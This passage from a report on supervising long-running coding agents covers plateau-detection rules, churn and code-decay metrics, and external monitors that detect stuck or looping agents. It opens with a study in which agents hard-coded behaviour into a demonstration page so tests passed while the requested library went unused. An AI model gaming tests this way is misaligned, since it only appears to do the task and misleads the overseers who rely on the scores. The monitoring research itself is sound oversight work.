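| Agent had access but didn't run them | 1 | 161 | 0 |

In those seven runs, the agent had written the behavior directly into the demonstration page. The library was unused, incomplete or, in one run, missing. Someone who wanted a reusable library would have been better off with an unfinished library that passed 165 tests than with a page that passed 222.

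Ma and colleagues confirmed their findings with a check that a supervisor can copy. They replaced the library's resizing code with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library had not contributed to the score. In another run, where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The study covers one task and two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the problem occurred even though the agents never saw the tests' code, so a supervisor who wants an independent measure also has to withhold the test results.

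### Current score, best-so-far score and yield

A project's current score is the score of its latest saved version. Its best-so-far score is the highest score of any version saved so far. The best-so-far score can never fall, so it makes a plateau easy to see but hides regressions.

One of Lyu and colleagues' runs with subagents on the Solidity compiler reached 50.4% after an hour but ended at 46.0% after four. A chart of the best-so-far score would have been flat for the last three hours, even though the program got worse. In a more extreme case, a new session that took over the delta code reached 747 passing tests after two and a half hours. The main agent then merged a subagent's changes and left conflict markers in the source file, so the program no longer built. The final version scored zero, but the best-so-far score was still 747.

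The current score shows such damage immediately, but it also drops when an agent temporarily breaks something during a useful reorganization, and it can hide that a better version exists. A supervisor needs both scores because the best-so-far score measures what someone could restore from the version history, while the current score measures what the next session will build on.

Neither score reflects how much work a gain took. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate yield, the gain in best-so-far score per 100 edit–test cycles. A cycle ends when the agent runs a test after at least one edit to the product, so repeated tests with no edits between them don't add cycles, and neither do untested edits.

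If each session of the invented project had 40 cycles, session 1 would raise the best-so-far score by 18 tests, or 9 percentage points, a yield of 22.5 points per 100 cycles. The yield would fall to 1.25 in session 4 and to zero from session 5 on. On delta, the lone agent's yield was between 0 and 0.7 once its score had passed 74%. A run with subagents still gained about 12 points per 100 cycles until it reached 83%, so there was plenty of room for improvement when the lone agent stalled.

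Yield helps distinguish a project that is waiting from one that is working without result, since a waiting agent completes no cycles. But like the best-so-far score, it doesn't reflect regressions. It also depends on the agent's habits. An agent that tests after every small edit will have a lower yield than one that makes the same progress in larger steps. If an agent stops testing altogether, its yield is undefined, which is itself a warning sign. Yield also ignores cost, and a cycle late in a long conversation can cost several times as much as an early one.

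### Two rules for declaring a plateau

A window rule raises an alarm when the best-so-far score has risen too little over a fixed number of sessions. For the invented project, the rule could raise an alarm when that score has risen by less than one test over three sessions.

A cumulative-sum rule keeps a running total, S, of how far the sessions have fallen short of an acceptable gain. If the supervisor considers three tests per session acceptable, then after each session

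S = max(0, previous S + 3 − net gain)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 10. A session that gains one test adds 2 to S, and one that loses a test adds 4.

| Session | Net gain | Best-so-far score | Rise over three sessions | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +6 | 136 | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 137 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 137 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | +1 | 137 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 137 | 0 | 11 |

Both rules first trigger an alarm at session 7, three sessions after the last new best score. The maximum in the formula prevents early gains from offsetting later stagnation. Without it, S would be −27 after session 3 and still −7 after session 10, so the alarm would never go off during the stall.

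In a project that gains exactly one test per session, the window rule never raises an alarm, but S grows by 2 each session and passes 10 in the sixth. That alarm is useful only if one test isn't worth a session. In a project that loses five tests per session, S passes 10 in the second session, while the window rule takes three sessions to raise an alarm. The cumulative sum detects the losses because it uses the net gain rather than the best score so far.

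Shorter windows and lower thresholds give earlier alarms but more false ones. Suppose a second project matches the invented one through session 6, then gains 12 tests in session 7 because the agent has finished a difficult reorganization. Any alarm before session 7 would have interrupted a project that was about to improve.

| Setting | First alarm in the stalled project | Alarm in the second project by session 7 |
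|---|---|---|
| Window of 1 session | Session 5 | False alarm at session 5 |
| Window of 2 sessions | Session 6 | False alarm at session 6 |
| Window of 3 sessions | Session 7 | None |
| Window of 5 sessions | Session 9 | None |
| S above 5 | Session 5 | False alarm at session 5 |
| S above 7 | Session 6 | False alarm at session 6 |
| S above 10 | Session 7 | None |
| S above 15 | Session 9 | None |

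The two projects have identical scores through session 6, so no rule based on the score could tell them apart by then. The only choice is how long to wait. A window of three sessions looks ideal here because the example was made to suit it. In practice, a supervisor should choose the settings beforehand, preferably by trying them on the saved histories of earlier projects.

An unreliable test that passes by chance can raise the best-so-far score by one and postpone the window rule's alarm by up to three sessions. The rule would avoid this delay if it counted only rises larger than the normal variation between repeated measurements of the same version.

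### A two-hour rule in practice

Lyu and colleagues used a window rule to save money on their longest runs. Once a run had passed 8 hours, they ended it if its best score had risen by less than 0.5% of the tests in the last 2 hours. On the Solidity compiler, which has 1,978 tests, a run had to raise its best score by at least 10 tests in 2 hours to continue.

The rule stopped the lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent on that task after 8.4 hours, while its score was rising again, so we don't know how much further it would have improved. The best-so-far score can miss such a recovery because, after a decline, it doesn't change until the program beats its previous best.

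The same rule would have worked well on delta, where the lone agent gained only eight tests in the last nine and a half of its 20 hours. The rule requires five new tests every two hours there, so it would have stopped the agent by hour 14.5. That would have saved more than five hours of work and lost at most eight of 949 tests.

The eight-hour minimum matters as much as the window. Without it, the rule would have ended Opus 5.5's run on delta during its plateau of almost five hours, before the score rose again. New sessions may also need a grace period. One new session took over a Solidity compiler that passed 1,314 tests, and three hours later the compiler passed only 1,298. The next session raised the count to 1,375, and it reached 1,424 by the end of the fourth session.

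*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* scored work every 30 minutes, which gives a broader idea of how often progress comes late. Of 693 runs, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour, and 60 passed only after that point. Among all successful runs, 42% took more than an hour. A fixed early cutoff would therefore end many runs that are still improving. The figures don't give the false-alarm rate of a plateau rule, because not all of these runs had gone flat. Regressions were less common, with 65 runs finishing more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles.

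But waiting is expensive. The third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solved tasks. A solution found in that hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first, because the model processed a longer conversation at every step. Li and colleagues ignored the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so the true ratio between these costs is probably smaller. These were single sessions of up to three hours, and a project that starts each session with an empty conversation would avoid some of this increase.

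### Why many alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate rule raises many false alarms if most projects are healthy most of the time. Suppose a supervisor checks 100 periods of work, and the project is stalled in 10 of them. A rule that catches 90% of stalls raises 9 correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 10% of the 90 healthy periods, it adds 9 false ones. Half of the 18 alarms are false, even though the rule is right in 90% of all periods.

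More generally, if p is the share of stalled periods, d the share of stalls that the rule catches and f the share of healthy periods in which it sounds, the share of alarms that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Stalled periods | Stalls caught | Healthy periods with an alarm | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 21% |
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 84% |
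| 10% | 90% | 2% | 17% |

These rates are invented, and none of the studies described here measured them for projects that span many sessions. A supervisor could estimate them by recording each alarm and whether it turned out to be correct. An alarm from the same rule is more likely to be correct late in a difficult project, when stalls are common, than in the first few sessions.

Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. If a healthy project has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one is 88%. The real figure would be lower because neighboring windows overlap, so the checks aren't independent. But a healthy project that runs for hundreds of sessions will almost certainly trigger a false alarm at some point.

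For this reason, an alarm should lead to a second check before anyone cancels the project. If that check is independent and equally accurate, it confirms 8.1 of the 9 correct alarms and only 0.9 of the false ones, so 90% of the confirmed alarms are correct. However, the two checks together miss 19% of stalls. The second check has to use different information from the first. Adding the cumulative sum to the window rule would achieve little, since both depend on the same test results, but a supervisor could look at whether the most recently fixed tests had passed before.

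One response to a declared plateau is to start a fresh session. This sometimes gets a stalled project moving, and it does little harm to a healthy one if the harness preserves the project's files and tools.

### Stopping when the text stops changing

All of these rules need a score, and many projects don't have one. An alternative is to stop when the agent's output no longer changes. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this on a loop in which one agent writes an answer, another criticizes it, and the writer revises it.

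After each round, a small model converts the draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then computes the cosine distance between the latest embedding and the previous one:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the drafts differ more in meaning. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds. Requiring two rounds prevents the loop from stopping at a single small revision between two large ones.

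Shrivastava compared this rule with several others on 60 questions that require facts from more than one passage. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the average after six rounds was 0.670.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used, compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when drafts stop changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
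| Keep the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Also have a model judge each draft | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

The rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But always stopping after three rounds saved more, and the first draft was at least as good as any later one. The questions were too easy to show what revision can achieve, so they were also a weak test of when to stop revising. Having a model judge every draft ended the loop sooner but more than doubled the cost.

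Choosing the best-scoring draft for each question after the fact would have improved quality by 0.115. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is harder than knowing when to stop. The true potential gain is probably smaller, because the judge's scores were noisy and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The study used a small model, and writing short answers is very different from working on a software project.

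The more basic limitation is that the distance compares drafts with each other, not with the goal. It is near zero whether the agent has settled on a correct answer or keeps repeating a wrong one. By this measure, the agents on Tan and colleagues' processor task would have looked finished, although much faster routines were possible.

The rule can also fail in the other direction, because a stagnating agent's reports may keep changing while the score stays flat. But a small edit can matter a great deal, like the three-line fix that ended Opus 5.5's long plateau on delta.

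Unchanging text is therefore best used as an easily checked signal to run the hidden tests, which take more resources. If they all pass, the work is probably finished. If many still fail and the agent isn't waiting on an outside event, it is probably stuck.

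## Code churn and code quality across sessions

A project's version history is available from the first commit and takes almost no effort or computing time to analyze, whereas hidden tests have to be written and run. A supervisor can use it to see how much code each session changed, whether sessions keep returning to the same files, and how much of the new code lasts, all without running the program. Only some of these figures are useful as warnings of stagnation.

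### What version history can show

Code churn is the number of lines added plus the number deleted, which Git counts for each file in every commit. An edited line counts as one deletion and one addition, so editing 50 lines gives a churn of 100.

A script can use the same history to measure how often different sessions edit the same file, how often a commit restores an earlier version, how much code exists in near-identical copies, and how many lines from session 3 still exist in session 20. If the project has an issue tracker, the script can also count reopened issues.

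In 2005, Nagappan and Ball found that relative code churn, the number of changed lines compared with the size of the code, is a good predictor of defects, according to *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019). The adjustment for size matters because changing 500 lines is close to a complete rewrite of a 600-line file but a minor edit to a large program. But predicting defects is different from detecting stagnation, because a project can change a lot of code, introduce many bugs and still gain features quickly.

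Thresholds from human projects may not suit agents. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those people made alone. A supervisor can often tell the two kinds apart in a shared project because many agents list themselves as co-authors of a commit, though a setting can turn this off.

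Repeated edits to the same files can mean that sessions keep failing at the same problem, or that the problem is hard. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a program written entirely by Claude, in which most blocks of code never changed after their first commit. Three modules accounted for 79.2% of the churn. Heavy editing was to be expected there because the modules did the program's main work, reverse engineering, which was exploratory. The commit history also left out many of Claude's mistakes, because tests caught the obvious ones before the code was committed.

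A commit that restores an old version is rarer and easier to interpret. If session 7 restores a file to exactly how it was at the end of session 4, none of the edits in between remain in that file, although they may have taught the agent something useful. A reopened issue similarly suggests that an earlier fix didn't last. In the invented project, the faults that the agent fixed twice would appear as reopened issues, as long as the agent reopened the old issue instead of filing a new one.

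### The survivor ratio

Churn doesn't distinguish between adding code and replacing it. The survivor ratio tries to do this by dividing the net change by the churn:

survivor ratio = (lines added − lines deleted) / (lines added + lines deleted)

A session that only adds lines has a ratio of 1, and one that deletes as much as it adds has a ratio of 0. A session that adds 400 lines and deletes 300 has a net gain of 100 lines out of 700 changed, a ratio of about 0.14. A ratio this low can come from useful cleanup or from wasted work. The agent might replace 300 lines of tangled old code with 400 lines of clearer functions, or it might commit a 300-line parser, delete it in the next commit and write another 100 lines.

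| | Useful refactor | Wasted rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 400 | 400 |
| Lines deleted | 300, all from earlier sessions | 300, all from this session |
| Survivor ratio | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| New lines left at the end | 400 of 400 | 100 of 400 |

The name is misleading because every new line survived in the first case. The age of the deleted lines, which Git can supply, distinguishes the two sessions. The ratio also depends on how often the agent commits. If the agent in the second case had made a single commit at the end, Git would have recorded 100 added lines and no deletions, giving the maximum ratio of 1. A cleanup that deletes 300 duplicated lines and adds 100 gets −0.5, even if it is the agent's most valuable work that week.

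*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) calculated the ratio for real work at a software company. It grouped 1,211 commits that developers had made with Claude in 23 repositories into 401 sessions, counting commits less than four hours apart as one session. Such a session could include several conversations with an agent, so it is not quite the same as a session in a harness.

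Excluding sessions that only added lines, the average ratio was about 0.55 for both Opus, the stronger model, and Sonnet. The ratio depended more on the repository and the developer than on the model. Developers may have given Opus harder work, which would hide an advantage, but a supervisor can't assume that a better agent will produce a better ratio.

Human sessions from before AI tools had a lower average, 0.39. This doesn't show that agents waste less, because the human sessions came from older repositories while the agents mostly worked in recently created ones, and a young program grows more than it changes. A comparison within the same period and group of developers also favored AI-assisted work, 0.54 to 0.42, but the developers chose which tasks to give the agent.

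### How long the code lasts

Tracking individual lines gives a better idea of what survives, but the answer depends on how they are tracked. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source repositories and analyzed them in 88 ways. The analyses differed, for example, in whether a line that moves to another file counts as the same line and whether renaming a variable counts as a change.

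When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed that code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, changed sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the analysis accounted for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in the same repository. Code from agents that developers supervised more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of analysis affected the size of that difference but hardly ever its direction.

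A supervisor can see a trend by using the same method throughout the project, without settling which method is right. Preferably, the method tracks lines when they move and excludes generated files and copied libraries. Survival can't be the target, though, because code also survives when nobody works on it. In the long delta run, the agent went hours hardly touching some of the features with the most failing tests, so their code would have scored well.

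Counting bug-fix commits has a similar weakness. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, rules that look for words such as "fix" in commit messages agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Language models reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people labeling the same commits. A language model is therefore the better choice for estimating how much of each session goes to repairs.

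### Why settling edits don't mean a settled project

Edits should get smaller as a program nears completion, and they did within the sessions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues studied. About half of the 401 sessions had only one commit and so couldn't show a trend. Of the rest, 70% had falling churn, and in the median session the later commits changed about half as much code as the earlier ones. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the commits, so it depended on their order.

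However, commits also tended to shrink in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools. In a fitted curve, each human commit changed about 0.86 times as much code as the one before, compared with 0.77 for sessions with an agent. People and agents both tend to make the big changes first and then polish, whatever state the project is in.

Suppose an agent in a stalled project makes three commits per session, changing 400, 200 and then 100 lines. Churn falls within each session because the agent is finishing its current task. But in the next session the agent picks a new task and starts again at 400 lines, so the project keeps changing 700 lines per session. To find out whether the project is settling, a supervisor has to compare total churn across sessions.

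Even falling churn across sessions can be a bad sign. In *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, changed lines fell from 97.4% of the code early in the work to 29.5% late in the work, partly because the same edit is a smaller share of a larger program. Meanwhile, the average cost of a step rose 2.2 times, and the share of steps that passed the tests of their main requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5%.

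### Measuring how code decays

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with their own early design decisions. It has 36 problems of 3 to 8 steps each, with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program in step 1 will have a lot to rewrite in step 2.

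*SlopCodeBench* starts each step in a new session. The agent gets the new requirements and its existing files, but no conversation from earlier steps and no access to the tests. This makes the benchmark one of the closer laboratory approximations of a project that spans sessions, although eight sessions is still a short project.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It starts by giving every function a mass:

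mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here means the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every added condition. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

A program might have one large function, with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and four small ones, each with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. If the agent adds a feature by extending the large function to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/460, or 0.78. If it instead writes two more functions the same size as the small ones, erosion falls to 200/350, or 0.57.

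Agents often took the first route. In one problem, Opus 4.7 let the program's main function grow from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. The agent wrote nearly the same pair of conditions for each of seven command-line options and never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

For comparison, the researchers measured up to 30 commits from each of 473 Python repositories by human developers.

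| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Per step, verbosity grew almost seven times as fast in the agents' programs as in the human repositories, and erosion grew five times as fast. These multiples are rough because the steps are not equivalent and the human growth figures are medians. An agent's step adds a set of requirements to a small new program, while a human step is the interval between two sampled commits in a repository that may be years old. The difference in the scores themselves is harder to dismiss, because hobby projects with few users scored about the same as major frameworks.

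Of the models tested, GPT 5.5 had the lowest erosion, at 0.49, and passed the most steps, though only 14.8% of them. Erosion rose from 0.70 with Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7, so newer models were not always tidier. All of these models have since been replaced.

Listing bad habits to avoid in the instructions improved the code at the start, and GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. In most cases the code still got worse from there, and GPT 5.5 passed only 9.2% of the steps. A supervisor should therefore track the trend in code quality, because clean code in the first session is weak evidence that the code will be clean in the tenth.

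Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which nearly doubled, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. So supervisors can run an ordinary duplicate-code detector without checking for the 137 wasteful patterns.

### Agents that rewrite what they already have

Duplication across sessions can be a form of lost progress, because the agent spends effort rebuilding functions the project already has. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries. Each task starts a new session, with the agent's earlier code still in place. A reference solution shows which existing functions each task could build on.

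The researchers ran four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 tasks. Of the functions that agents had written earlier and the reference solution used, agents called 83.9% in the second task of a chain but only 69.1% by the fifth. Pass rates barely changed, so a supervisor watching only the tests would have missed this decline.

In every setup, the agents opened the files containing at least 98.9% of those functions and read some of the relevant lines, but still often wrote something else. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a task can have more than one good design.

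RepoReuse also counts a function as rewritten if the new code doesn't call that function but calls at least 80% of the functions it calls. The share of chains with at least one rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. This measure is cumulative, so it can never fall. If every task had the same independent 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, 52% of chains would contain one after five tasks. The figures fit a steady rate of duplication rather than a rising one, though even a steady rate is a problem in a project of several hundred sessions.

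What the agent learns about earlier work makes a large difference. The researchers tested three versions of the instructions with one model, Qwen3.7-plus.

| What the agent received about its earlier functions | Own functions reused | Chains with a rewritten function after five tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| Names, locations and short descriptions | 67.8% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
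| Complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

A short list of the agent's own functions more than doubled their reuse, while the complete source code did no better than nothing. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Agents with the list also read less of the original library and reused less of it, 50.5% compared with 58.9% for agents that received nothing. An inventory of existing functions is easy to add to a handoff note, but it should cover the whole project and not just the agent's own work.

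### Whether poor code slows later sessions

If declining code quality makes each session harder than the last, erosion and duplication could predict stagnation. Two experiments tested part of this idea by giving agents the same task on different versions of the code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent write new ones. They kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to solve later issues, once starting from the agent's code and once from the original human code. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it solved fewer issues when starting from the agent's code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since each agent tried each issue only once per version.

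Among 405 cases where only one of the versions led to a solution, agents' changes to how functions check their inputs or handle errors raised the odds that it was the human version by a factor of 1.83. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human code would have stopped with an error. But a second model, which the researchers used to trace the failures, connected only about a fifth of the failures to these changes. Complexity didn't explain the drop either, since four standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length had no detectable influence.

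Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents through three tasks in a row. They compared agents working on top of their own earlier changes with agents working on top of the developers' changes, in 1,996 pairs. The solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents worked on top of their own changes, and 14.0 points lower when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

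Nearly all of this drop in performance came from earlier tasks the agent had got wrong. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier task, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all its earlier tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (56.6% and 54.3%). The size of the agent's earlier change, which is close to what churn measures, had no detectable effect on the next task.

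The two studies disagree about whether code that passes its tests can still make the next agent's work harder, though both conclude that complexity is not the main reason. Pan and colleagues mostly used small programs and small changes (a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions), while the largest drop in Patel and colleagues' study came from a benchmark of larger edits to professional code. Two or three steps may also be too few for untidy code to cause problems. No one has tested whether erosion slows a project after 50 sessions.

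For now, a supervisor who has to choose between cleaning up the code and fixing code that fails tests it used to pass should fix the failures first. Agents rarely fix them unprompted in later sessions, and a broken function also makes new tasks harder.

### Comparing a project with its own history

Whether a session's churn is unusual depends on the project's recent sessions, since no amount is normal for all agent projects. A session that changes 700 lines is worth checking if the last ten averaged 150, but not if they averaged 650.

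Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared how long repositories took to accept or close agents' pull requests (proposed code changes). About two-fifths of the variation in that time was between repositories, even after accounting for the agent, the type and size of the change, and visible features of the repository. In 280 repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. A supervisor can therefore learn even less about agents than about people from an average across many repositories.

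Waiting times don't measure churn, but the number of changed lines in a pull request showed a similar gap. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 182 repositories in which differences between projects explained nearly all the variation in how agents' code fared against human code.

A supervisor can take the median of the last ten sessions as a baseline for each measure. Because this baseline moves, it can hide slow decay. If the share of duplicated code rises by half a percentage point per session, each session looks similar to the ones just before it, but after 40 sessions the share has risen by 20 points. A second, fixed baseline from early in the project would reveal the increase. It shouldn't include the first session or two, when nearly all the code is new.

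A supervisor may also need to reset the baseline when the model changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, on several measures, code quality and later maintenance differ more between agents than between agents and people. Without a new baseline, the supervisor could mistake the new model's coding style for a change in the project.

### Which signals warn early

Duplication and erosion can rise while the tests still pass, so they can give an early warning that the code is getting worse. They don't show that the project has stopped improving, so a sensible response is to spend a session on cleanup rather than halt the project. Restored files and reopened issues are more direct signs of stagnation, because they show sessions undoing or repeating earlier work. A single case may be a deliberate reversal of a failed experiment, but repeated cases deserve attention even before the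 score stops improving.

Churn, the survivor ratio, line survival and repeated edits need to be interpreted alongside an outcome measure. Churn, for example, means different things depending on how the hidden-test score is changing.

| | Score rising | Score flat |
|---|---|---|
| High churn | Productive building | Stagnation, or a reorganization that hasn't paid off yet |
| Low churn | Small, effective fixes | Finished, waiting, or out of ideas |

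Dividing churn by the number of additional passing tests makes a stall easy to see. If every session of the invented project had a churn of 700 lines, the agent would have changed 58 lines per additional passing test in the first three sessions, and 4,900 lines for the single additional test that passed in sessions 4 to 10.

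## Monitors and evaluators outside the agent

A supervisor with thousands of sessions to check can use a separate program or model that raises an alarm when the project seems to have stalled. These monitors differ mainly in the data they can access. The simplest compare the last few actions of one session, and others read its whole transcript. Outcome evaluators measure the result and don't use the agent's text.

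### Detectors for repeated actions

OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, includes a detector that is on by default and can halt a session when it finds one of five patterns:

- the same action gives the same result four times
- the same action ends in an error three times
- the agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress
- two actions and their results alternate for six cycles
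- the session keeps running into errors because its context window is full

The detector compares the tool, the content of the action and the agent's stated thought. It ignores timestamps, but an agent that words its reasoning differently each time might go undetected.

Other detectors define repetition differently. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the agent a reminder after five identical calls in a row. Any change in the arguments resets the count, so an agent can read a long file page by page without triggering the reminder. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a call as a loop only if its result is also the same as before. This suits coding agents, which run the same test command after every edit and learn something whenever the output changes.

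Repetition within a session is a fairly good sign that a run will fail. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated when the agent takes the same action in the same state for at least the third time. Across three sets of interactive tasks, 159 runs contained such a step, and 135 of them failed. A rule that halted every run at its first repeated step would also have stopped the other 24, which succeeded.

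*CANDID* (2026) reduces this risk with a second check. A simple rule flags possible repetition, then a model checks the task, the current screen and the recent actions to determine whether progress has stopped. However, the same model controls the agent, so it may miss the same problems in both roles.

None of these rules is designed to find repetition across sessions. The OpenHands detector reads only the history since the last user message, so a harness that opens every session with a new prompt resets the detector. An agent could run the same failed experiment once in each of twenty sessions without triggering an alarm. To catch this, a supervisor would have to look for repeats in a log of all sessions.

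### Scoring each turn

Agents can also stagnate without repeating an action exactly. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems and on questions that require web searches. The small models often kept searching for nearly the same thing after the first attempts failed.

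To measure this, the researchers gave every turn a stagnation score between 0 and 1, calculated in three ways. The first measures how much of the turn's wording appears in the same order in an earlier turn. The second compares embeddings, so it also detects an idea repeated in different words. Both compare the turn with the most similar earlier one, because a loop can span several turns. For the third, a large model reads the earlier turns and judges whether the current one makes progress.

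The three scores agreed closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. A supervisor could therefore start with word overlap, which takes very little compute, before having a model read every turn. But the agreement shows only that the scores measure much the same thing, which may not be stagnation. Some tasks naturally involve similar turns, so Cao and colleagues mainly looked at how much higher a small model scored than GPT-4.1 on the same tasks. They used that difference to train the small models and didn't set a threshold for an alarm.

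The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and each run was a single task. In a project of many sessions, these scores could mislead in both directions. An agent might score high because it repeats a long edit–test cycle, even though the product is improving. In the invented project, the agent could score low because it works on different faults in each session, even though the total stays at 137.

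*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier trained to recognize when an agent is stuck. The classifier reads the agent's last few actions and the reasoning behind them, and if the estimated risk passes a threshold, a larger model takes over. Wei and colleagues found the classifier accurate enough to control this switching, but they trained it on labels that a stronger model had assigned after reading the same short windows, not on measured outcomes.

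The classifier doesn't receive the task description, because Wei and colleagues regard being stuck as mainly a matter of behavior. They added a second monitor for agents that do plausible work toward the wrong result. It reads the task description and picks out moments when the agent seems to have reached a milestone. A stronger model then compares the screen with the one saved at the previous milestone and checks whether the work still serves the user's goal. The second monitor suits long projects better, since an agent in a stalled project may be doing sensible work that no longer matters.

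### Adding up weak signs

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines six signs of trouble into one alarm, computing a risk score at every step. These signs include how much the agent writes, whether the screen shows anything new, and phrases such as "going in circles" in its reasoning. The agent attempted 361 desktop tasks in programs such as a web browser and a spreadsheet, and failed 71.

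The monitor then applies the cumulative-sum formula to these scores. The same formula can also detect a plateau in test results. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of them. The alarm caught 42.3% of the failed runs, with a median of 31 steps left, and sounded in 6.6% of the successful ones. At those rates, the 361 tasks would produce about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones.

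When Kumar and colleagues used the alarm to decide which tasks to hand to a stronger planning model, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. An alarm that misses more than half of all failures can still be useful if responding to it takes few resources and does little harm.

Much of the monitor's ability to detect failures came from run length, because failed runs tend to be longer. On finished runs, token count alone separated failures from successes almost as well as the full set of signals (0.80 compared with 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The other signals helped more during a run, when the monitor caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for token count alone with the same allowance for false alarms.

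Phrases about changing course or being stuck appeared in the agent's reasoning in 83% of failed runs, but also in 45% of successful ones. This kind of evidence may also become scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The monitor was weak at detecting failures that happened quickly and quietly, and it could miss stagnation across sessions in a similar way. If every session finishes its small task without difficulty, each one resembles the successful runs that set the threshold.

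### A monitor that redirects the work

Some monitors intervene without stopping the agent. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets a published AI paper's code to run and then tries to beat the paper's results. One of the system's eight agents is a monitor that runs outside the main loop and reads messages, tool calls and results as they arrive.

The monitor first infers which phase the work is in, such as installing software or running an evaluation. It then looks for signs of a dead end, such as repeated setup changes that never work, repeated attempts to install the same failing package, or long stretches of output without progress. Its advice is deliberately general: it might tell the agent to set up the software by hand, consult a guide to common failures, or give up on an unpromising fix. It also enforces limits on time and the number of rounds.

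AutoSOTA keeps notes outside the conversation, including a list of every idea with the attempts made and their outcomes. A detector restricted to recent actions lacks this record.

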